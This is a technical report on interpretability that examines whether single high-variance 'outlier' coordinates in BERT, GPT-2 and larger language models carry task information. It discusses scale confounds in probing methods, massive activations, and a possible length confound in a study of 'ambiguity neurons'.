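Fukuhata and Kano's results suggest that BERT had many useful coordinates. Even when they drew only 75 random sets of three coordinates, the top five sets all scored at least 93% on SST-2. A given coordinate appears in 75 such sets only 0.3 times on average, so five good sets would have been very unlikely if only one or two coordinates had carried the sentiment. The results support the finding that a few coordinates can suffice, but they do not show which ones, because Fukuhata and Kano did not compare accuracy with variance.

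### The sentiment neuron

The same question, whether one coordinate is special or just one of many that would work, had already come up with the sentiment neuron, a unit that tracked sentiment in the recurrent network of Radford and colleagues. They found it without a scan, by looking at how much each unit contributed to a classifier trained on all of them. On IMDB film reviews, the unit's values formed two separate humps, one for positive reviews and one for negative. This separation is ideal for a threshold rule and explains how one cut-off could do almost as well as the whole representation.

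Donnelly and Roegiest, in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations* (2019), tested how much the other units knew. They used the published network and four sets of reviews, and trained classifiers on all the units, on the sentiment neuron alone, and on everything except the sentiment neuron:

| Dataset | All units | Sentiment neuron only | Sentiment neuron deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST (film reviews) | 91.76% | 88.52% | 91.87% |
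| MR (film reviews) | 87.52% | 84.52% | 86.96% |
| CR (product reviews) | 91.38% | 88.33% | 90.72% |
| IMDB (long film reviews) | 92.28% | 91.46% | 91.77% |

Deleting the neuron never lowered accuracy by more than 0.66 points, and on SST it raised accuracy slightly. The small gap between the neuron alone and the full representation, which had impressed Radford and colleagues, also depends partly on the dataset. The neuron came within a point of the full representation on IMDB but fell about three points short on the three sets of short reviews.

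Donnelly and Roegiest then trained a classifier on each unit separately, which is a coordinate scan. They found other units that rivalled the sentiment neuron, along with many that predicted sentiment poorly. They also drew 1,000 random sets of 100 units, and most of these sets beat the sentiment neuron on SST. This comparison favours the larger sets, and a single unit that performs nearly as well as 100 others is still unusual. But the result rules out the claim that nearly all the information about sentiment was in that unit.

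Donnelly and Roegiest also trained their own network, and it developed a sentiment neuron too, with the signs reversed, so the original was not a fluke of one training run. Radford and colleagues had used each unit's value after the last byte, which made their method sensitive to how a text ended. When Donnelly and Roegiest added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every SST test sentence, the accuracy of the classifier on all units fell from 91.76% to 52.17%. A classifier using each unit's average over the whole text was less accurate on the original sentences, but adding the word did not reduce its accuracy.

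### Larger models

Rudman and colleagues expected outlier dimensions to matter in larger models too, because they persist in GPT-2, which is a decoder like most of the largest language models. As of October 2026, no published study seems to have repeated their comparison of accuracy with variance on larger models, but several studies are similar enough to be informative.

Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, examined the last layer of eight pretrained models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They defined an outlier as a coordinate whose median value is among the most extreme 1% of all values in the layer, so a coordinate that always equalled 50 could qualify despite having zero variance. They found between 4 and 38 outliers per model. Setting these to zero cut next-token prediction accuracy from 49.9% to 32.2% in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model,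 but made almost no difference in two of the others. When they kept only the outliers and set all other coordinates to zero, Pythia-12B predicted "the" for 15,272 of 50,000 passages.

In most of these models, the outliers make the model more likely to predict common words. This helps it predict text, but is no particular reason to expect the outliers to separate positive from negative reviews. Macocco and colleagues did not train classifiers for such tasks, so whether the outliers can do this remains an open question.

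Evidence from pretrained GPT-2 also suggests that the variance pattern may depend on fine-tuning. Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, found that two directions held 90% of the variance in GPT-2's final layer but contributed almost nothing to next-token prediction. Across six models of up to 7 billion parameters, keeping predictions nearly intact took 70–90% as many dimensions as the full representation has. These findings don't contradict the result for fine-tuned GPT-2, because Quemy studied directions that blend coordinates, and next-token prediction is a much broader task than sorting reviews. Both results could hold if fine-tuning encodes the class labels in coordinates that already vary a lot. The variance of GPT-2's largest outlier rose from about 619 to 3,512 during fine-tuning, which fits this explanation but doesn't establish it. The highest-variance coordinates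 of a large pretrained model therefore may not be the best place to look for task information.

Newer work confirms that a single coordinate can be a very good classifier in a larger model. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* tested one coordinate of an attention head's output in each of five Qwen and Gemma models as a classifier for when the model was looking up a domain name or IP address in its prompt. The coordinate was the one whose removal most harmed the model's answer, so a scan might not have ranked it first. Its AUC was 1.000 in three models and 0.969 in a fourth, but the result for the fifth, Qwen3-8B, was weak.

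These scores fell on records from a different source. Without retraining, the single-coordinate classifiers had AUCs of 0.535, 0.422, 0.285, 0.866 and 0.463, so three of the five ranked the examples worse than chance. Classifiers that used whole attention heads still had AUCs of 0.971 or above. Testing on held-out examples from the original dataset would not have revealed this drop.

Other recent results agree with Donnelly and Roegiest's finding about random units. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) looked for signs that a language model was about to give a false medical answer, and ranked neurons by their individual AUC. In every model it tested, a random set of 500 neurons did at least as well as the full layer. *NeuroActiSep* (2026), which detects factual errors from feed-forward neurons, found that random sets drawn from all layers did better on average than equally large sets of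 its top-ranked neurons, in all three language models. It also compares against the lowest-ranked neurons, but warns that these may score badly simply because their values vary little between inputs.

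## Why high-variance coordinates score well

Neurons that vary a lot may score well for reasons that have little to do with the task, just as neurons that barely vary can score badly for that reason alone. Rudman and colleagues found that accuracy rose with variance for most models and tasks, and concluded that some models store task information in outlier dimensions. But this pattern can arise in at least three ways, which can occur together in the same model. Separating the classes along a coordinate increases its variance. Some scoring methods favour coordinates with large values. High-variance coordinates may also follow some other property of the text, such as punctuation, that happens to correlate with the label.

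### Separation creates variance

Suppose that the two classes are equally common and that a coordinate follows a bell curve with variance σ² in each class. If the class means lie a distance g apart, each is g/2 from the overall mean. A sentence's distance from the overall mean then has two parts: its distance from its own class mean, and a shift of g/2 up or down, depending on its class. The parts are uncorrelated, so their variances add:

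total variance = σ² + g²/4.

The total variance is the within-class variance σ² plus the between-class variance g²/4. Since the separation δ is g/σ, the total also equals σ²(1 + δ²/4).

The best cut-off lies midway between the class means, δ/2 standard deviations from each. Its accuracy is Φ(δ/2), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

| Separation δ | Accuracy of the best cut-off | Total variance ÷ within-class variance |
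|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 54.0% | 1.01 |
| 1 | 69.1% | 1.25 |
| 3 | 93.3% | 3.25 |
| 4 | 97.7% | 5 |

These are textbook formulas. Applying them to outlier dimensions is a derivation made here, not a published finding.

Suppose every coordinate has the same within-class variance, and fine-tuning separates the classes along just one of them. By the time a threshold on that coordinate is 97.7% accurate, its variance is five times that of the others. Rudman and colleagues count a coordinate as an outlier at about this level, although this one was not unusual before fine-tuning. If fine-tuning instead separates the classes along many coordinates to different degrees, variance and accuracy have a perfect rank correlation, even though high variance did not make any coordinate informative.

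A coordinate is less likely to reach five times the average variance when many coordinates separate the classes, because they also raise the average. If 60 of 768 coordinates separated the classes equally well, each would need a δ of about 5.1 to reach that level, which corresponds to 99.5% accuracy.

On the other hand, the bell-curve formula probably underestimates how much variance fine-tuning creates. A fine-tuned classifier is often confident even when it is wrong, so its sentences may form two tight clumps, with the misclassified ones in the wrong clump. Suppose the clumps are centred at −5 and +5, each with a variance of 1, and 9% of the sentences in each class are in the wrong one. A threshold is then about 91% accurate and the total variance is 26. For the same accuracy, the bell-curve formula gives a total of only 2.8 times the within-class variance. Such clumps could explain why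 BERT's largest variance rose about 49-fold during fine-tuning while its best coordinate's accuracy averaged 82%. Rudman and colleagues report only total variances, which aren't enough to confirm this.

Class separation can't fully explain why high-variance coordinates score well. The largest variance in GPT-2 was already 619 before fine-tuning, when the model had seen no task labels. In a pretrained model where the class means differ by only 0.2 standard deviations on a coordinate, the separation adds just 1% to that coordinate's variance. If accuracy still rises steeply with variance in such a model, there must be another reason.

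### How scoring methods respond to scale

Multiplying a coordinate by ten multiplies its variance by a hundred but adds no information. Exact cut-off search is unaffected, unlike the fixed grid that Rudman and colleagues used. Several other common methods respond to scale too:

| Method | Effect of multiplying a coordinate by ten | Coordinates it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Exact cut-off | None | Neither large nor small |
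| Logistic regression with an L2 penalty | The same predictions incur 1/100 of the penalty | Large |
| Gradient descent, stopped early | The weight grows 10 times as fast and its effect 100 times as fast | Large, up to a limit |
| Ranking by raw mean difference | The score is 10 times higher | Large |
| Ranking by weight size, trained to convergence with no penalty | The score is 10 times lower | Small |

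By default, scikit-learn adds an L2 penalty, which penalises w². If the penalty is w²/2, the loss is summed over n sentences, and half the sentences come from each class, a coordinate with variance s² that is only weakly related to the label keeps roughly n·s²/(n·s² + 4) of its unpenalised weight. With 500 sentences, a coordinate with variance 0.1 keeps 93% of its weight, while one with variance 0.01 keeps 56%. The lower-variance coordinate therefore gets a worse log loss than its information about the label warrants. Its accuracy does not suffer if the classes are balanced and symmetric, because the cut-off stays midway between them. When one class is more common, the reduced weight shifts every prediction towards that class, and accuracy can fall to that of a constant guess.

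The effect is stronger in a probe that uses all coordinates. If two coordinates carry exactly the same signal and one is ten times larger, the weights with the smallest L2 norm for a given output give the larger coordinate ten times the weight of the other. About 99% of the signal then reaches the output through the larger coordinate.

Stopping gradient descent early has a similar effect. Starting from zero, with balanced classes and a learning rate η, the first step gives a coordinate a weight of η·g/4. This weight separates the classes in the output by η·g²/4, which grows with the square of the coordinate's scale. For a coordinate centred on zero, fitting the weight takes on the order of 4/(η·s²) steps. At η = 0.1, that is 40 steps for a variance of 1 and 4,000 for a variance of 0.01, so a probe that stops after a few hundred steps has barely begun to fit the smaller coordinate. The advantage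 has a limit, because at this learning rate the steps start to overshoot once the variance exceeds about 80. Adam gives every weight a first step of about the same size, so a coordinate ten times larger has 10 times the effect instead of 100.

This may matter inside the model as well as in the probe. A classification head is also a briefly trained linear classifier; Rudman and colleagues used two to five epochs. If the head comes to rely on coordinates that are already large, fine-tuning will push the classes apart mainly along those coordinates. That would explain how GPT-2's existing outliers came to predict the labels so well, but the published accuracies do not test this hypothesis.

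Ranking by raw mean difference is the simplest method and probably the most vulnerable to the variance confound. Antverg and Belinkov's version, called Probeless because it needs no classifier, ranks coordinates by the absolute gap between class means, summed over all pairs of classes. A coordinate with a gap of 2 and a standard deviation of 10 ranks above one with a gap of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, although the best threshold is 54.0% accurate on the first and 69.1% accurate on the second. Gaps that arise by chance also grow with a coordinate's scale. In a sample of 250 sentences per class, an uninformative coordinate with the variance of fine-tuned GPT-2's largest outlier would typically show a gap of about 5, which is larger than the gap for a coordinate with a within-class variance of 1 that classifies 97.7% of sentences correctly.

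Probeless did well when Antverg and Belinkov changed the top-ranked coordinates and observed the model's predictions. But their most effective intervention moved each coordinate by a multiple of the raw gap that Probeless uses for ranking, so the coordinates it selected were the ones that moved furthest. They do not discuss scale, which could account for part of the method's advantage.

Ranking by weight size tends to favour low-variance coordinates instead. Antverg and Belinkov's Linear ranking trains a probe on the whole vector and sorts the coordinates by the average size of their weights. If a coordinate's values are ten times larger, a fully trained probe with no penalty gives it a tenth of the weight, so it drops in the ranking. A penalty complicates this because it shrinks the weights of low-variance coordinates most. By the approximation above, coordinates with a variance near 4/n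 (0.008 for 500 sentences) then get the largest weights for a given δ. Multiplying each weight by its coordinate's standard deviation, or standardising before training, gives a fairer comparison.

### Where outlier dimensions come from

Some coordinates are unusually large even before fine-tuning. Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, traced them to the normalisation layer, LayerNorm. LayerNorm standardises the entries of a vector, then maps each standardised entry x̂ to γ·x̂ + β, where each coordinate has its own learned scaling factor γ and bias β. A large γ increases the coordinate's standard deviation, while a large β shifts its mean without changing its variance.

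Kovaleva and colleagues looked for coordinates where both γ and β were at least three standard deviations from the average in at least half of the layers. BERT-base had two, at indices 308 and 381. When they pretrained a smaller BERT, one coordinate out of 512 met the criterion by the end. The weights began to diverge after about 50,000 steps, around when the model's loss began to fall.

It is less clear what these coordinates respond to. Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, measured how the size of BERT's values at 308 and 381 correlated with the token's frequency in the pretraining data. Both correlated with frequency much more than random coordinates did, but not in every layer. For 381, the correlation was strongest in the middle layers and near zero in the first and last ones. For 308, it was strong in the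 early layers and had faded by the final ones. Frequency therefore explains the last layer, where Rudman and colleagues ran their scan, less well than the layers before it.

Puccetti and colleagues also found two similar coordinates in a vision transformer, and disabling both cut its accuracy on a 100-class image task from 92.5% to 84.9%. They found none in models trained on proteins or audio, and suggest this may be because those models have small vocabularies of 30 to 40 tokens.

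Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, plotted the values of the highest-variance coordinate in the second-to-last layer of four models. These values often depended on whether the token was a full stop or the first token of the input. Such a coordinate could easily produce a peak in a scan. Suppose it equals 100 at a full stop and 0 elsewhere, and the researcher averages over tokens. A five-token sentence with one full stop gets a value of 20, and a twenty-token sentence gets 5. If one class tends to have shorter sentences, the coordinate will predict the label without representing anything about the task. Reading only BERT's start marker, which is the same token in the same position for every sentence, reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because attention brings in information from the rest of the text.

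In larger models, the link with frequency involves the words that the model predicts as well as those it reads. Macocco and colleagues measured how much each coordinate of Pythia-12B's last layer contributed to the score of each possible next token. For the common tokens that the outliers favour, the 36 outliers together contributed about as much as the other 5,084 coordinates combined. They favoured "the" even where the other coordinates outweighed them and the model correctly predicted another word, such as "States". Macocco and colleagues therefore compare the outliers to a constant term. Because these outliers hardly change, a threshold on one of them is poorly suited to telling sentences apart.

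The training history of Pythia-12B also suggests that a model does not need outliers to predict common words too often. Pythia-12B already did so at step 500, when it had only one outlier and removing that outlier did not change its accuracy. It did not develop many outliers until around steps 3,000 to 4,000. Five of the eight models that Macocco and colleagues studied used outliers to favour frequent tokens, and the other three showed no clear sign of doing so.

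Researchers do not fully agree on what causes outlier dimensions. Rudman and colleagues report a consensus that the cause is uneven token frequency, but Zhang, Liu and Shao (2023), in *Fine-tuning Happens in Tiny Subspaces*, list a rival account that attributes them to layer normalisation and positional embeddings. The accounts may be compatible, since token frequency and position could influence which values become large while the normalisation weights make them large.

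Papers also define "outlier dimensions" differently. Rudman and colleagues say their variance rule follows Kovaleva and Puccetti, but Kovaleva and colleagues selected coordinates by the size of the weights. Puccetti and colleagues did the same and also required that removing the coordinate be at least five times as damaging to accuracy. Macocco and colleagues used the median activation, and Zhang and colleagues use the term for individual weights that change abnormally during fine-tuning. A finding about outlier dimensions in one paper may therefore concern coordinates that would not qualify in another.

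### Do they harm or help?

Timkey and van Schijndel make the best-known case that outliers are harmful. Researchers often compare two representations by cosine similarity, which multiplies them coordinate by coordinate, sums the products and divides by both vectors' lengths. In two layers of the language model XLNet, a single coordinate contributed about 99% of the average similarity between random tokens. In the final layer, that coordinate had a mean of 180, while the others averaged close to zero. Yet setting it to zero barely changed the model's predictions, as did zeroing the dominant coordinates in GPT-2's final layer. Standardising every coordinate brought the similarities closer to human judgments in nearly all layers. Other researchers have gone further and tried to make representations isotropic, with variance spread evenly over all directions.

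The main evidence that high-variance coordinates are useful comes from removing them. Kovaleva and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on GLUE tasks and then set the LayerNorm weights for coordinates 308 and 381 to zero in every layer. Accuracy fell by 20.8 points on SST-2 and 12.2 on QNLI, whereas removing random pairs made almost no difference. Puccetti and colleagues repeated the experiment over five fine-tuning runs and again found large losses. Rudman and colleagues attributed the losses to task information in the outlier coordinates.

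Two other results in Kovaleva and colleagues' paper count against that explanation. When they removed the same two coordinates before fine-tuning, BERT learned the tasks almost as well as usual, losing at most 2.9 points, so it can evidently store the task information elsewhere. When they removed the outliers only from the last layer, the model could still fill in missing words largely as well as before, but its performance fell further as they included earlier layers. This suggests that much of the damage comes from disrupting later computation, although they did not run this layer-by-layer test on GLUE.

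Puccetti and colleagues describe one way this disruption could happen. In BERT, many tokens attend to punctuation and special markers, and in the example they show, this pattern disappeared when they removed the outliers. A coordinate could therefore be essential to the model without containing any information about sentiment.

Removing outliers made BERT predict frequent words more often, but made most of Macocco and colleagues' models predict them less often. Macocco and colleagues suggest that the type of model (BERT is an encoder, theirs are decoders) and the definition of an outlier may explain the difference.

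Much of the remaining dispute is between claims about different things. A coordinate can make cosine similarity useless and still be necessary for prediction. The effect of removing outliers from GPT-2 also depends on how many one removes. In the 770-million-parameter version, Kovaleva and colleagues found that removing one outlier throughout the model raised the loss only from 3.0 to 3.2, but removing six increased perplexity (the exponential of the loss) more than 300-fold. There is strong evidence, at least in BERT, that outliers matter to the model's computation, but this evidence gives much weaker support to the idea that they matter because they hold the answer to the task.

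### Telling the explanations apart

The easiest check is to standardise every coordinate on the training sentences and run the scan again. If the ranking changes, the scoring method is sensitive to scale, and if it stays the same, scale effects in the scoring method do not explain the peaks. Any plot of the new scores should still use the original variances, because every coordinate has a variance of 1 after standardisation.

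The next step is to compare each coordinate's variance on the same sentences before and after fine-tuning. If a coordinate predicts the label well and had ordinary variance in the pretrained model, its high variance probably results from the separation between classes. If its variance was already high, there is another cause. Models seem to differ in this respect, judging by the published outlier counts. Most of fine-tuned BERT's outliers were new, while GPT-2's count rose only from 6 to 8. Pythia-410M's count rose from 11 to 129 (pooled over all tasks and seeds after fine-tuning), while its largest variance fell from 12.15 to 6.48. Fine-tuning may have created many modest outliers and shrunk the original ones.

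Plotting accuracy against within-class variance removes the part of the variance that comes directly from the gap between the class means. If the upward slope disappears, separation probably caused it. A slope that remains is harder to interpret, because sentences far on the wrong side also increase within-class variance. In the example with clumps at −5 and +5, they raise it to about 9, although each clump has a variance of only 1. The median distance from the class median is a better measure of spread in such cases, since a small share of misplaced sentences hardly affects it.

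It also helps to compare each peak with other coordinates of similar variance, for example the 20 whose variances in the pretrained model were closest to its own. If they score nearly as well, the peak is no more informative than expected from its variance. Matching on variance after fine-tuning can show that high variance alone is not enough for a high score, but not why a particular coordinate scores well. For example, two coordinates can both have a total variance of 5 when one has a within-class variance of 1 and classifies 97.7% of sentences correctly, and the other does not separate the classes at all.

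The last check is to scan the same representations for labels unrelated to the task, such as whether a sentence contains a comma or is longer than average. A coordinate that predicts both sentiment and commas may depend on punctuation. The researcher can test this by repeating the sentiment scan on sentences where commas are equally common in both sentiment classes. Shuffled labels can't reveal this problem, because no coordinate predicts them better than chance on new sentences, whatever its variance. Antverg and Belinkov used a different kind of random label, which assigns every occurrence of a word to the same arbitrary class. Such labels show how much a probe can memorise about particular words, which is a concern for large probes but hardly for a single cut-off.

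## A worked case: ambiguity neurons and question length

In the earlier example, averaging over tokens turned a coordinate that is large only at full stops into a measure of sentence length. Something similar may have happened in a study of ambiguous questions. In *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) reported that one to three coordinates, which they call "ambiguity-encoding neurons", are enough to tell ambiguous questions from clear ones. Other researchers had already found huge, nearly constant values in at least one of these coordinates.

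### How the study found its coordinates

The study used three models trained to follow instructions, Mistral 7B, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Gemma 7B. The questions came from two datasets, AmbigQA and SituatedQA, which pair ambiguous questions with clearer versions. In AmbigQA, "Who won MVP at the All-Star game 2018?" becomes "Who won MVP at the NBA All-Star game in 2018?" In SituatedQA, the clearer version adds a time or place, so "Who was the president in 1989?" becomes "Who was the president in 1989 in Russia?"

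Zhang and colleagues averaged each question's token vectors at layer 14 and trained a linear probe on 400 questions from each class. They ranked the coordinates by the absolute value of their probe weights, added random noise to the top k, and chose the k at which the probe's accuracy fell most sharply. This gave one coordinate for Mistral, one for Gemma and three for LLaMA. They then trained a new classifier on those coordinates alone and tested it on 1,000 other questions from each class. For Mistral and Gemma, this classifier is a threshold on a single number.

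| Model | Coordinates | AmbigQA: these alone | AmbigQA: full probe | SituatedQA: these alone | SituatedQA: full probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2070 | 90.30% | 93.30% | 92.35% | 94.14% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 788, 1384, 4062 | 88.60% | 90.65% | 94.00% | 95.40% |
| Gemma 7B | 1995 | 92.00% | 95.25% | 96.90% | 97.10% |

Existing methods, which prompted the models to spot ambiguity or measured how uncertain their outputs were, reached at most 62.1% on the same questions.

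The selection procedure is weaker evidence than these accuracies. A weight's size depends on the coordinate's scale as well as its information. Noise of a fixed size also changes the probe's output in proportion to the weight, so adding it to the coordinates with the largest weights changes the output most, almost by definition. But the accuracy on 2,000 held-out questions is good evidence that these few coordinates predict the label. It remains unclear whether they track ambiguity or something correlated with it in these datasets.

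### Massive activations

In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that a few values inside language models are thousands of times larger than the rest. They call a value a massive activation if its magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude in the same hidden state. In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations occur only in coordinates 1415 and 2533, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. The largest averages 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, while the median magnitude is about 0.2. The massive activations appear at layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30.

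These values seem to act as a constant that the model adds to its computation. Once they appear, later tokens attend mostly to the tokens that carry them, and receive nearly the same vector whatever the text is about. Sun and colleagues suggest that models use the first token because it is the only one that every input is sure to have. When they trained a small GPT-2 with an explicit constant built into the attention step, it developed no massive activations. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) reproduced this in GPT-2, but the same change made almost no difference in a LLaMA-style model with a billion parameters.

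*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traced massive activations to one early layer in each model, which is layer 7 in Qwen3-4B. There, the normalisation step enlarges the first token's vector much more than the others, and the feed-forward step amplifies it further. Later layers pass the resulting vector along the residual stream, and its direction is nearly the same for every input.

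Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, traced the trigger for massive activations to a single number. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, coordinate 894 of the input to the second block's feed-forward step was 8.8 for the first token of one example and no more than about 1 for the other tokens. This type of feed-forward step multiplies two weighted sums of its input together, so the effect of a large enough input grows with its square, and an input of 8.8 has roughly 77 times the effect of an input of 1. Nearly all of that effect passes through one column of the step's output weights, and a few very large entries in that column determine where the massive activations appear.

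To test this, Mao and colleagues fed random vectors into the step. Moving the largest value to coordinate 894 produced massive activations, while moving it to either of two other coordinates did not. They found a similar trigger in five other models, including an 8-billion-parameter one based on Llama, but they don't know why a particular coordinate becomes the trigger during training.

### Are these the same coordinates?

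In Mistral, the best coordinate for detecting ambiguity, 2070, is almost certainly one that has massive activations. Sun and colleagues found massive activations at coordinate 2070 in both Mistral-7B and the related Mixtral-8x7B. They used an earlier version of Mistral than the ambiguity study did, but they report that instruction tuning leaves the positions largely unchanged. Owen and colleagues confirmed that the later version, 0.3, also has massive activations, though their text doesn't name the coordinate. Mistral's vectors have 4,096 coordinates, so the two findings are very unlikely to match by chance.

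The match is unconfirmed for the other two models. Sun and colleagues plot massive activations in LLaMA3-8B, the predecessor of LLaMA 3.1 8B, but don't give coordinates in the text that we could compare with 788, 1384 and 4062. Mao and colleagues give coordinate 717 for their Llama-based model, but this is the trigger in the input to the feed-forward step, so we shouldn't expect it to match. Owen and colleagues found massive activations in Gemma-7B, also without naming coordinates in the text. Anyone who can run these models could check for a match by printing the largest values at layer 14 for a single sentence.

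### How averaging turns a constant into a length

Suppose a coordinate has the value M at the first token and is near zero at all the others. Its average over T tokens is then about M/T. If M = 300, the average is about 25 for a 12-token question and about 20 for a 15-token question.

A threshold on this average is a threshold on length, so predicting "ambiguous" when the average is above 22 is the same as predicting it when the question has 13 tokens or fewer. The size of M doesn't affect accuracy as long as M/T is large compared with the contribution of the other tokens. A fixed instruction in front of every question would not matter much either, since it lengthens all the inputs equally and leaves their order by length unchanged.

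M may be exactly constant in this study. Inputs to these models usually begin with a special start token, and because the models are decoders, that token's vector cannot depend on the question that follows. If the massive activation occurs at this token, the coordinate's value there contains no information about the question. Dividing by T then introduces the information about length.

The clear questions in both datasets are rewrites with added detail, so they tend to be longer. A coordinate that follows M/T would be higher for ambiguous questions (or lower, if M is negative), and a classifier could use this difference to tell the two kinds of question apart without any representation of ambiguity. This explanation is this report's inference from the separate studies, and no published work seems to have tested it. The ambiguity study describes no control for length.

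The formula M/T fits some models better than others. In LLaMA-3-8B, *House of Cards* (2024) found massive activations at the start marker but not at full stops, so M/T should be a good approximation for LLaMA if its three coordinates are the massive ones. Their averages would then be rescaled versions of the same number and should be almost perfectly correlated across questions, which would be easy to check.

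In Mistral, Sun and colleagues also found massive activations at punctuation and at words with little meaning, such as "and", "from" and "of". If one such word in the 15-token question also has the value 300, the average rises to 600/15 = 40, and the longer question scores higher than the shorter one. Coordinate 2070 may then reflect a mixture of length and the number of small connecting words. This mixture could also separate the classes, since the added details in both example pairs include the word "in". In Mixtral, some of these extra massive activations moved to the start marker when the input had one, which would bring the average closer to M/T.

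### Does the evidence favour ambiguity or length?

Zhang and colleagues offer several results as evidence that their coordinates represent ambiguity in general. For example, classifiers trained on either dataset also worked on the other, and the same coordinates ranked highest in both. Question length would produce the same pattern, because both datasets make questions clearer by adding words, and massive activations stay in the same coordinates whatever the input.

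They also ran their classifiers on 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, a set of mostly unambiguous trivia questions. The classifiers labelled between 88.7% and 98.5% of them as clear, depending on the model and the training data. Trivia questions often contain several clues, which may make them long, so this result could reflect question length. The test also has only one class, so a classifier that always answered "clear" would score 100%.

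The third result is that accuracy levelled off before layer 5 in all three models, and Gemma's single coordinate passed 90% by layer 2. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that the models recognise ambiguity early. But Sun and colleagues found that Mistral's massive activations also appear at layer 2, and *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) found that the start marker's vector in Gemma 7B is very large from the beginning. We would expect length, or any other surface property such as whether the question contains a place name, to give high accuracy in the first few layers. Such early accuracy is harder to reconcile with a judgement that depends on working out what the question means, though a model might detect missing details quite early.

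However, the clear questions may not be long enough for length to explain these accuracies. Suppose lengths in each class are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 tokens. For a length cut-off to be 90.3% accurate, as Mistral's coordinate was on AmbigQA, the clear questions would have to be 5.2 tokens longer on average. To match Gemma's 96.9% on SituatedQA, they would have to be 7.5 tokens longer. In both example pairs above, the rewrite adds only two words. If that is typical and each word is one token, length alone would give an accuracy of about 69%, and the coordinates must carry other information too. If most rewrites add many more words, length could account for nearly all of the accuracy.

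### The steering experiments

Zhang and colleagues also tested how changing the coordinates affected the models' behavior. They took the averaged vectors of 100 ambiguous questions that the model had declined to answer and 100 clear questions, and computed the direction along which these vectors varied most. They then added a multiple of this direction to the model's hidden states, in either all coordinates or only the selected ones.

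They tested this on 500 ambiguous questions that the model had originally answered directly, and used GPT-4.1 to judge whether it now abstained, either by asking for clarification or by declining to answer. They also subtracted the direction on questions where the model had abstained. The last column below shows how often the model still abstained when they *added* the direction on questions where it had already abstained. All the figures are for AmbigQA.

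| Model | Now abstains: selected coordinates | Now abstains: full vector | Now answers: selected coordinates, reversed | Still abstains: selected coordinates, not reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 18.0% | 68.8% | 20.2% | 94.6% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 52.0% | 62.8% | 56.2% | 98.8% |
| Gemma 7B | 13.2% | 53.6% | 18.4% | 97.0% |

The last two columns show that the effect of altering a massive-activation coordinate depends on the sign of the change. In LLaMA, subtracting the direction turned 56.2% of abstentions into answers, but adding it did so for only 1.2%. This difference is evidence that the alteration does more than disrupt the model and change its answers at random, so these coordinates can influence whether the model abstains.

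That isn't enough to show that the neurons represent ambiguity, because the intervention may have made the models more reluctant to answer in general. Zhang and colleagues counted "I do not have real-time information" as an acceptable abstention, and one of their examples of successful steering is Gemma replying this way when asked for the current prime minister of Iraq.

Zhang and colleagues also calculate that the selected coordinates have 10 to 100 times as much effect per coordinate as the larger sets they tried. But a direction of greatest variation has its largest entries in the coordinates that vary most. If averaging makes the massive-activation coordinates vary by several units while most others vary by a fraction of a unit, the selected coordinates received much larger changes than the rest. A fairer comparison, which they did not run, would apply changes of equal size to randomly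 chosen coordinates.

### Tests that would settle it

The test that takes the least compute needs only the language model's tokenizer. A researcher can count the tokens in each question, fit a single cut-off to the 800 training questions, and score it on the 2,000 test questions. If token count alone is about 90% accurate, the coordinate's accuracy is not evidence of an ambiguity signal. If token count is closer to 69% accurate, length cannot be the main explanation. For Mistral, a second version of the test should also count punctuation and short connecting words.

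Another test is to compare ambiguous and clear questions with the same number of tokens. Alternatively, a researcher could lengthen the ambiguous questions without clarifying them. For example, "Who, as a matter of interest, was the president in 1989?" is longer than the original and just as ambiguous. The added words should move a coordinate's value towards the "clear" side if it tracks length, but hardly change it if it tracks ambiguity.

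The most direct test is to leave the first token out of the average. If that token is the start marker, this discards no information about the question, because the marker's vector is the same for every input. A coordinate that represents ambiguity should therefore predict it about as well as before, whereas one that depended on M/T should lose most of its accuracy. In Mistral, the researcher would also have to leave out any other token with a massive activation. This could remove some information about the question, so a drop in accuracy would be harder to interpret.

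## Peaks produced by chance, small test sets and seeds

Some peaks arise by chance and disappear on new sentences. A scan scores hundreds of coordinates on the same examples, so the best one can score quite well even if none of them carries information about the task. By contrast, a coordinate that tracks question length would keep scoring well on new questions from the same datasets, as long as the clear questions there are also longer.

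### How well the luckiest coordinate does

If no coordinate carries information about the label and the two classes are equally common, a rule based on one coordinate classifies each held-out example correctly with probability one half. Its accuracy over n examples then varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 0.5/√n. RTE has 277 validation pairs, according to TensorFlow's catalogue of datasets, so the standard deviation is 0.5/√277 = 0.030, or 3 percentage points.

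A single useless coordinate will rarely score above 56%, but the best of 768 should score about 59.5%. The highest of 768 independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 3.17 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 0.030, that gives 0.5 + 3.17 × 0.030 = 0.595.

| Task | Validation examples | Standard deviation of one score | Expected best of 768 |
|---|---|---|---|
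| RTE | 277 | 3.0 points | 59.5% |
| SST-2 | 872 | 1.7 points | 55.4% |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 0.7 points | 52.1% |

This overestimate is selection bias, which arises because the researcher uses the same sentences to pick the best coordinate and to report its score. On new sentences, that coordinate would score about 50%.

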